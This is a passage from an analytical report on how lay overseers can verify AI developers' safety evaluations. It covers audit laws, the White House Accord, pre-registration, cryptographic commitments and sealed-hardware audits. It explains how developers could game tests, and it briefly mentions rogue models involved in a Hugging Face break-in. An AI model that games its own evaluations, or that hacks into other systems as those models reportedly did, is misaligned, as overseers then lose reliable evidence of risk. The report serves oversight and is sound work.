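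They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, much less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

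Whatever the level, a reader has to check what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate finding can mislead. A company might have one well-controlled flagship model and a riskier internal version that its staff use with wider permissions. It might protect its public service well but leave the model files poorly guarded, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Or it might change the model after the auditor leaves. A lay overseer can guard against some of this by requiring every report to list the systems the auditor examined, the systems the auditor left out, and the changes that would make the conclusion no longer valid.

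### What current rules cover

Rules in force or pending in late 2026 mostly use the words "auditor" and "evaluator" without naming an assurance level. It is more useful to compare them by which of the seven claims an outsider must vouch for and who receives the result.

| | Illinois Act | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Independent auditor, every year from 2028 | External auditor or evaluator | External evaluators of the model |
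| Procedural claims | Covered where the Act or the developer's framework requires the step | Covered where the step is one of the company's controls | No outside certification |
| The test would have revealed the danger | Outside the compliance question | Outside the question about controls | Evaluators provide evidence by testing the model themselves |
| The threshold and response keep the risk acceptable | Outside the compliance question | Outside the question about controls | The developer makes the case, and the EU's AI Office can challenge it |
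| Recipient | A state agency and the attorney general, with a redacted version for the public | A committee of the company's board | The AI Office |
| Legal force | Civil penalties | None | A voluntary code tied to a binding law |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act goes a significant step further than the laws of California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

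The auditor mainly evaluates whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must also assess internal controls and governance, identify material deviations from the law, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill counts later fine-tuning towards that total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

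The audit extends to safety tests because the Act requires a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework has to include thresholds, and the developer has to review its risk assessments before deploying a model or making significant use of it internally. If the framework requires a biology test on every release candidate, the auditor can check whether the developer ran it. But the auditor may have no rule to apply to failed or discarded runs if the framework doesn't cover them. The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit, so meeting them doesn't show that its safety tests are adequate.

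Cooley expects AI audits to go further than this and involve judgements about whether models are safe and safeguards work. The duty to assess internal controls might support that reading, since it is hard to assess a control without asking what it achieves. But the Act requires a verdict on compliance, and an auditor worried about liability has good reason not to go far beyond that. The framework must also provide for outside evaluators, so a technical opinion on the model may well exist before the audit begins. The auditor would then confirm that the developer used evaluators as promised, without endorsing their findings.

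The word "substantially" also leaves room for judgement. Suppose a developer ran nine of the ten tests in its framework. An auditor might reasonably call that substantial compliance if the missing test covered a minor risk, but not if it was the only test for biological weapons. The Act requires the auditor to identify material deviations, and deciding which deviations are material takes technical judgement. An agency without experts could ask for a list of every deviation, material or not, alongside the verdict. That list would resemble the findings from agreed-upon procedures, and the agency could take any items it did not understand to a specialist.

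The Act sets general requirements for auditors' competence and methods. Auditors must have appropriate expertise, be free of certain conflicts of interest and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", in Cooley's summary. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are rules for auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has separate standards for other subjects, which do not let accountants give limited assurance on whether a client obeyed a law. They must either give reasonable assurance or perform agreed-upon procedures, so an accountant's verdict of substantial compliance should rest on a good deal of evidence. It is harder to predict how much evidence would support the same verdict from an AI evaluation firm, which may know far more about models but have no tradition of assurance levels.

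Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Lawyers' summaries differ on whether these officials get the full text or a redacted one. A redacted report would be much less useful to them, because the details a company is most likely to want to remove, such as which tests the model nearly failed, are the ones an outside expert would need to advise them. The Act also exempts specified information from the state's freedom of information law and gives private citizens no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Others will therefore have few ways to obtain any information withheld from the officials.

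Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about the report than the fine. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that companies review how legal privilege applies to the process. This risk should encourage developers to fix problems before an auditor finds them. It also gives them a reason to write frameworks with fewer firm commitments and to prefer an auditor who interprets the remaining ones narrowly.

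Because the audit is yearly, it is of limited use in judging any particular release. An auditor who reports in early 2029 on the developer's conduct in 2028 may be describing tests of models that customers no longer use. The officials will learn whether the company tends to keep its word, but an overseer with two weeks to decide about a new model needs a report on that model.

### California and New York

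Cooley notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. In California, then, the developer itself vouches publicly for all seven claims and risks a penalty if the state can prove that a statement was false. The attorney general would usually need a leak, an incident or a missing document to start from, as in the cases the Midas Project exposed.

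Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with verification more directly. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Such a certificate would come closer to certifying the substantive claims than anything in the Illinois audit, because the private body would have to set standards for acceptable risk as well as check whether the developer kept to its own. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give the certificate, and judges are no better placed than a state agency to tell whether the standards were strict enough. AB 1405 proposed a state register in which AI auditors would enrol, and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. An overseer could use the register to see who is in the business and whether anyone has complained, but not to find out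 what any particular report had certified.

### External evaluation under the EU Code

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties apply to every such developer that sells in the EU.

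The Code's safety and security chapter commits a company to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar enough to one whose safety it has already established. It can also skip it if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because the field is small, companies could find the second exception easy to invoke, so the AI Office would do well to check when each search began and whom the company approached, which it can do without any knowledge of AI.

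These evaluators do a different job from the Illinois auditor. They test the model, which provides evidence on whether the developer's own tests missed something, but nobody asks them to confirm that the developer reported all its runs or followed its release rule. The Code defines a qualified evaluator mainly by expertise in the risk and skill in testing models, and does not require a conclusion at any stated level of assurance. Two evaluators could both report finding nothing alarming, one after four days and the other after two months, and a reader would have to study their methods to see how much the difference matters.

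The company sends its model report, with any available reports from the outside evaluators, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If no outsider took part, the company must explain why one of the exceptions applies. Unlike an Illinois emergency agency, the Commission has the power under the AI Act to demand access to a model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to do so. It can therefore look beyond the records when it has doubts about a report, provided it has enough skilled staff to recognize when doubt is warranted.

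### The White House Accord

The chief American arrangement is much looser. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported as a voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a partisan news site, reproduces much of the wording. It sets out four layers:

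- Each company puts in place internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
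- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

Accountants would call the external assessment a test of controls. The phrase "as intended" means that the auditor judges the controls against the company's own intentions. If a company intends to run one short biology test before each release and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. The auditor might also rerun the test or criticise its design, but the company could refuse to pay for that and still comply with the Accord.

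The auditor reports to the board committee, which may have no more expertise than the Illinois agency and is less independent of the developer. None of the four layers provides for sending a copy of the report to the government or the public. A negative finding might therefore reach only people who have a duty to the company's shareholders. They could at least delay a release, which most outside overseers can't do at present.

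The Accord contains no penalties, though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce the shared criteria an auditor needs, but the audited companies would write them.

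On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set some deadlines. CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still described the Accord as nonbinding after the meeting.

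The companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditor may sign a contract without knowing what controls there will be to examine. This may do little harm if the contract lets the auditor widen the work later. But if it fixes the tasks in December, the company will have settled the scope before anyone outside could compare it with the standards. The January committee meetings will also come too soon for a thorough assessment, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a control that began operating in January will have almost no history to test.

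Professional auditors have objected that the Accord sets no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. A similar commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible audit market protects the public and protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing poor work.

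Both writers have a commercial interest in the answer. As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter entry requirements would favour firms that already hold accreditation and might keep out small technical groups that know a great deal about models but have never applied for it. Still, anyone can check the complaint against the text. One company could hire a firm to perform five agreed-upon procedures over a week, and another could pay for reasonable assurance on a full year of controls. Both would have worked with an external auditor, and a board member, minister or journalist who heard only that could not tell the two engagements apart.

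Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai also accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The article praises one product that draws on both, combining an established kind of audit of a company's security controls with technical tests of the company's AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Rules like the ones Desai proposes would make it easier to believe an auditor who reports that a control worked, but companies would still decide which controls to have and how high to set the threshold for holding back a model.

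## Rules fixed before the results are known

A developer that chooses its testing rules after seeing the results can usually find rules that the results satisfy. An overseer reading only the finished report would need a specialist to notice this, because it requires knowing which choices were unusual and how much each one changed the score. Comparing the report with a plan that the developer filed earlier takes much less expertise. A clerk who doesn't know whether 60% is a sensible limit can still see that the limit was 60% in the plan and 65% in the report.

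### What the plan has to settle

The comparison covers only what the plan contains. In the invented biology case, the agreement specifies 200 tasks, three settings and a limit of 60%, but leaves other choices open. A fuller plan would settle eight items.

| Item | What the plan could require | What the developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The fingerprint of the release candidate and a list of the software around it | Test a weaker version than the one it ships |
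| Tasks | The 200 tasks, or the method for drawing them from a larger bank | Replace tasks the model solves with harder ones |
| Settings | Exact prompts, tools and time allowed per task | Drop the setting in which the model did best |
| Number of attempts | Five attempts per task in the third setting, and one complete run of each setting | Repeat the whole test until a low score comes up |
| Scoring | Credit if any attempt succeeds, with refusals counted as correct | Average the attempts, or count refusals as wrong |
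| Exclusions | The grounds for dropping a task or a run, and who decides | Declare solved tasks faulty and drop them |
| Threshold | 60% or more under any one setting | Raise the limit, or average the three settings |
| Consequence | No release until a new version passes the same test | Release the model with a warning attached |

Even a little freedom on one item can let a developer turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a model passes a 200-task test by scoring below 60%, and it has a 62% chance of solving each task, independently of the others. It should fail, but it has about a one-in-four chance of passing a single run by luck. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a pass rises to about 77%. The developer could also exclude tasks after seeing the results. A model that solves 125 of the 200 tasks scores 62.5%, but throwing out 13 of the solved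 tasks as badly written lowers the score to 112 out of 187, or 59.9%.

Some tasks are badly written, so a plan shouldn't ban excluding them. It could instead name someone to decide which tasks are faulty without seeing the model's answers, and require the developer to report the score with and without those tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, shows how many such choices an ordinary evaluation involves. On one set of hacking challenges, the model made 16 attempts at each, and OpenAI scored it on success within 12. On another test, OpenAI scored single attempts over three runs to measure consistency, and it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because the rest had technical problems. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.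 OpenAI disclosed all of these choices, and each may be sensible, but a layperson can't tell from the finished report whether it settled on 12 attempts before or after it saw the scores.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call something observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they could also prove it to an outsider who can enforce the contract, such as a court. A homeowner and a builder may both know that the plastering is careless, but the homeowner may be unable to prove it to a judge. A contract that ties payment to "careful work" is therefore hard to enforce, and the parties may instead tie it to something cruder, such as the number of coats of plaster.

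In a safety evaluation, the developer's engineers and an embedded evaluator might both see that the team made a half-hearted effort at elicitation. If they give the overseer opposite accounts, the overseer can't tell which is true, though it can verify that the log contains five attempts at each task. How much can be verified also depends on who is checking, since a court that hears expert witnesses can verify more than a clerk can. Even the embedded evaluator can't observe some facts, such as whether the developer first tried the test privately on its own machines.

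A plan written in verifiable terms gives the developer a reason to meet those terms but little reason to do more. For example, a developer required to make five attempts per task can comply by making five poor ones. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a contract rewards only the measurable parts of a job, people shift their effort towards those parts.

According to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed, no contract covers everything, so a great deal depends on who has the right to decide what it leaves open. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations of an internal safety group, and a committee of its board oversees those decisions. The company therefore keeps the right to settle unforeseen questions unless a law or agreement gives that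 right to someone else.

### What happened when medical researchers had to register their plans

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. A trial that measures deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes may show an improvement in one by chance, and researchers can then claim that this was the outcome they set out to test. Researchers are asked to name their main outcome in advance on public registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

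*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. It found 55 that cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

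Registration coincides exactly with the later period, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether researchers had switched to tougher comparisons, but about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed results towards benefit. Journals' preference for positive findings is also unlikely to be the cause, because most trials of this size get published whatever they find. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

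The timing is a further weakness, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, according to the start dates in the paper's own data. The researchers on those trials can't have registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before they started, so at best they named their main outcome partway through.

The better evidence comes from within the later group. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If researchers had been free to choose the measure after seeing the results, they could have reported almost half of the trials as successes, close to the earlier 57%.

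Registration does little if nobody compares the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The researchers checked each article for the outcomes specified before the trial began, which they took from the protocol or, if they could not find one, from the register. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without labelling them as new.

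The researchers then sent the journals 58 correction letters. The journals published 23, and two of the five rejected every letter they received. Editors at one journal wrote in an email that interested readers could make the comparison themselves. All five were listed as endorsing a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes, but one journal said it had never required authors to comply with it.

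Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the switches misled anyone about a treatment, so the 87% measures how often reporting rules were broken and is little guide to how many conclusions were wrong. It does show that making a plan public does not ensure that it is followed. Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, and not all of the work was clerical. In one exchange, editors mistook a measurement four weeks after treatment ended for one in the fourth week of treatment. A plan meant for a lay overseer should therefore use labels that the report has to repeat word for word.

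### Two ways in which AI tests differ from trials

Fixing the plan in advance stops both drug researchers and AI developers from picking among results. But a developer may not need to pick, because it hopes for a low score on a dangerous task, and a careless test tends to produce one the first time. Carelessness is less useful to a drug researcher, who usually hopes to find an effect that a careless trial tends to hide.

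The other difference is that an AI evaluation is quick enough to rehearse, unlike a five-year trial on thousands of patients. A developer can run 200 questions privately in an afternoon and then file a plan that it knows the model will pass. The date on the plan proves only that it was filed before the official run. The overseer can make rehearsal less useful by waiting until the developer has filed the model's fingerprint, then drawing 200 task numbers at random from a bank of 2,000 that an outside group keeps secret. The overseer needs no knowledge of biology to draw the numbers, but somebody has to write, protect and pay for a bank ten times as large as the test.

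### Sealing a plan with a fingerprint

So far the overseer has trusted records that the developer controls. Cryptography can replace part of that trust. The simplest tool is a hash commitment, which uses the same kind of file fingerprint (a hash) that identifies a model.

The developer finishes its plan, adds a long random number to the end of the file and computes the file's fingerprint. It sends the overseer only the fingerprint, and the overseer records the date. After the test, the developer hands over the file. The overseer computes the file's fingerprint, and if it matches the one sent earlier, the overseer knows that this exact file existed on the recorded date.

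The method works because nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The random number prevents guessing, because if the file contained only the words "threshold 60%", anyone could compute the fingerprints of a hundred such phrases and see which one matched.

A cryptographic commitment is useful when the plan has to stay secret for a while, for instance because it contains hazardous test questions. An overseer that may read the plan at the start doesn't need one. Making a commitment costs almost nothing and requires only free software. But the developer could commit to ten different plans and later reveal the one that suits it, so the overseer should accept only one commitment per release and treat a refusal to reveal the plan as a breach.

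The same tool can protect a log. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, an overseer who has already received a later fingerprint can detect the deletion of run 14, because the remaining entries will no longer produce that fingerprint. This method can't detect a run that the developer never logged.

### Running the test inside a sealed processor

A commitment fixes what the developer promised and cannot show that the test took place as promised. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens there. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it has loaded. The audit then goes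 as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The sealed environment starts from publicly known software, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation of both.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed environment can open them.
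4. The environment computes fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. It signs a statement tying that score to those three fingerprints and publishes it in a public log.

The test hides the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer, which removes two common reasons for refusing it. An overseer can check the final signature with ordinary software, without understanding the questions.

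The score still applies only to the model that was tested. To tie it to the model the public uses, Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service in sealed environments too. These would compare the model's fingerprint with the one in the log, not start if the two differ, and attach a signed statement to every answer. If the developer serves customers from ordinary machines, the audit can't prove that they are using the tested model.

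Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an open model much smaller than a frontier model. They ran it on Amazon's servers, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, and had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general-knowledge questions, while the full version scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. Compression caused part of the difference. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but a developer required to score below a limit would still benefit from the lower score.

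Running the model in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics processor and leaves out the sealing, which roughly doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on graphics processors that support sealing, though in 2025 they found that such processors could not yet be combined to hold a larger model.

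Everyone involved must also trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments. The developer could run the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions. The biology agreement's second and third settings include web search, a difficulty the prototype did not face. The web is outside the sealed environment and changes from day to day.

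### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The developer first commits to its model by publishing the model's fingerprint. It then runs the test and produces a short proof that a model with that fingerprint gets the reported score on the test questions. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing else about the model. Producing the proof is slow because software must turn every multiplication and addition inside the model into an equation and prove that all the equations hold, and a large model performs an enormous number of them for each word. Schnabl and colleagues describe a 2024 system of this type, by South, Camuto and colleagues, as orders of magnitude slower than sealed hardware. For the largest models, the method is still a research aim.

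The three techniques cover different parts of the five procedural claims.

| Claim | Hash commitment | Sealed environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | No | Yes | Yes |
| On the released model | Only if someone trustworthy takes both fingerprints | Only if the public service is sealed too | Only with further proofs for the public service |
| By the agreed protocol | Fixes what the protocol was | Yes, for the steps in the test code | Yes, for the steps in the proof |
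| With all results reported | Exposes deleted log entries | Proves one result and leaves out runs elsewhere | Proves one result and leaves out runs elsewhere |
| And followed the decision rule | Fixes what the rule was | The overseer compares score and decision | The overseer compares score and decision |

Reporting is the weakest row in the table. The sealed environment partly remedies this by publishing one attestation when it starts and another when it finishes. An overseer who finds a start attestation with no matching score can ask whether the machine crashed or someone stopped the run because it was going badly.

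### When the developer rewrites the rule

None of these techniques can stop a developer from changing the rule itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to apply matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans for reducing risk now appear in a public roadmap of goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

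Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as some models had clearly approached a limit but it was unclear whether they had crossed it. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft to be "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but had decided against this because it would defeat the policy's purpose.

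The ambiguity explains less of the change than the difficulty of meeting the higher safeguards does. By Anthropic's account, it applied safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so uncertainty had not stopped it from following its rules. Uncertainty did weaken its case for getting other companies and governments to act. Anthropic's third reason, that the higher safeguards were out of one company's reach, is the one that bears on a promise to pause, and a lay overseer cannot judge whether it is true.

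An overseer could judge the timing of the change. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which is better than doing so afterwards. But the new version took effect on the day it was announced, so outsiders had no time to object. The new version also gave overseers more to check, including risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, review by outside experts. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. An overseer reviewing a test from that spring would first have to establish which version applied when the test was run.

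*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends revising policies in general and argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. That is a fair aim for a company's own staff, but an overseer without expertise can't tell a good reason from a bad one, so it has to rely on rules about when and how policies change.

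### When the rule has two readings

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a clause that OpenAI reinterpreted without changing its wording. OpenAI gave its narrower reading in a note to the system card on the day it released the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the clause could seem to require misalignment safeguards for high cyber capability alone, regardless of the model's long-range autonomy. It promised clearer wording in future.

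Each side has some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary written before the dispute, listed the misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of high cyber capability. A careful reader with no stake in this model had therefore read the clause as the Midas Project did, but was unsure. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X, in a post Nolan quoted, that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI replied that neither substitute tests nor the judgement of its internal experts had shown long-range autonomy. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

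OpenAI handled two uncertainties about its model in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high level for hacking, but treated it as high because it could not rule that out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. A framework could settle this in advance with a one-sentence rule for inconclusive measurements, which a layperson could enforce.

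A similar argument followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, who both thought that, on a plain reading, the models involved had reached the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI also has a second, partly overlapping document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's law. Goldacre and colleagues found the same problem in medicine, where one trial had three different sets of planned outcomes on file from the same period.

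### When the test goes out of date

A fixed test gets easier as models improve. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but stronger models come out before such studies finish. OpenAI introduced a simulated-network hacking test in April 2025 and had expanded it three times by February 2026. It also removed trivial puzzles from its set of hacking puzzles in July 2025, and it has stopped reporting results on school-level and college-level puzzles.

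A plan that froze the April 2025 tests would have kept the results fully comparable, but they would have become less and less informative to an overseer. However, a developer that is allowed to replace its tests at will can also replace one that its next model is about to fail. An overseer who sees only that the test changed can't tell whether the developer replaced it for that reason or because it was no longer informative.

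### Changes that a lay overseer could police

A disclosure rule from medicine is a workable starting point. Goldacre and colleagues counted an altered outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan. They followed the rule themselves, declaring two measures they had added at the end of their study. The rule required only disclosure, though editors at one journal had complained that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship".

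Disclosure alone is too weak for a release decision, where the harm may come before anyone reads the explanation. California's SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which can be after the new rule has already decided a case. A stricter agreement could contain these terms:

- The developer keeps one governing text on file with the overseer, and no other document can override it.
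- A change takes effect 30 days after filing and never applies to a model whose testing has begun. The developer can lower a danger threshold at once.
- Each filing shows the old wording beside the new and gives a reason.
- If a clause has two reasonable readings, the stricter one applies until the developer amends it. Courts often treat unclear contracts in a similar way, by reading them against the party that wrote them.
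- If the developer cannot measure something that a rule depends on, it acts as if the model had crossed the line.
- Before it retires a test, the developer runs the old and new tests on the same model, and the stricter outcome governs that release.

A clerk could enforce most of these by checking dates and documents. The fourth is harder because the overseer has to decide whether a reading is reasonable, but it can do that with a lawyer's help and often without an engineer's. The fifth could be burdensome, since evaluators cannot yet measure several of the abilities that frameworks mention, and a developer might respond by removing those abilities from its framework. The last can hold back a harmless model because of an obsolete test that every new model fails, so the agreement would need to let named specialists waive it.

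A developer can also get around the waiting period. If it expects its next model to cross a limit, it can file a looser limit a month before testing starts without breaking any rule. The overseer will at least know about the change in advance, and can ask a specialist about that change alone instead of the whole framework. Brundage and colleagues would also make an audit finding expire automatically when one of its stated assumptions stops being true. If the finding on the biology test assumes a 60% limit and a particular fingerprint, the overseer can withdraw it the day either one changes, without showing that the model has become more dangerous.

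## What accurate records cannot show about a safety test

Suppose the developer in the biology case filed a complete plan, followed it and gave the overseer honest records. The fingerprints match, the run numbers have no gaps, and the limit matches the plan. In its best setting, the model solved 82 of the 200 tasks, well short of the 120 that would have blocked the release. Even though all five procedural claims are true, the model might still be able to help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

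Some of the remaining doubt comes from chance. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all tasks of this kind, a score of 41% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The developer could narrow the margin by adding tasks, but it would only learn more precisely how the model does on similar tasks under similar conditions. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what people use it to measure, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not make it more valid.

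### How much a pass is worth

Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 100 are dangerous, and a test that every safe model passes. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, ten of them pass along with the 900 safe ones. A model that has passed then has a 10 in 910 chance of being dangerous, or 1.1%. The chance is higher if the test is worse:

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
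|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |

If a share *p* of models is dangerous and the test catches a share *c* of those, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

The chance of danger was 10% before anyone ran a test. A pass on the best of these tests cuts it to about a ninth of that, while a pass on the worst hardly changes it. The developer could comply perfectly in all three cases and hand over files that look the same, so the overseer can't tell from its compliance which row applies. Without other information, the overseer could treat the rows as equally likely. That gives an average catch rate of 50% and a 5.3% chance of danger, but the 5.3% would mostly reflect the overseer's ignorance.

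The 10% share of such models that are dangerous is also an assumption. If the share is 1%, the three results are 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.9%. The overseer would need specialists to estimate both this share and the catch rate.

A developer could measure the catch rate by running the test on models already known to be dangerous, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on patients with a known diagnosis. But it would need many such models. If the test caught ten out of ten, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74%, because a test with that rate would catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. Researchers might also have to make the dangerous models themselves, and those may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous unintentionally.

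### Weak effort and unsuitable tasks

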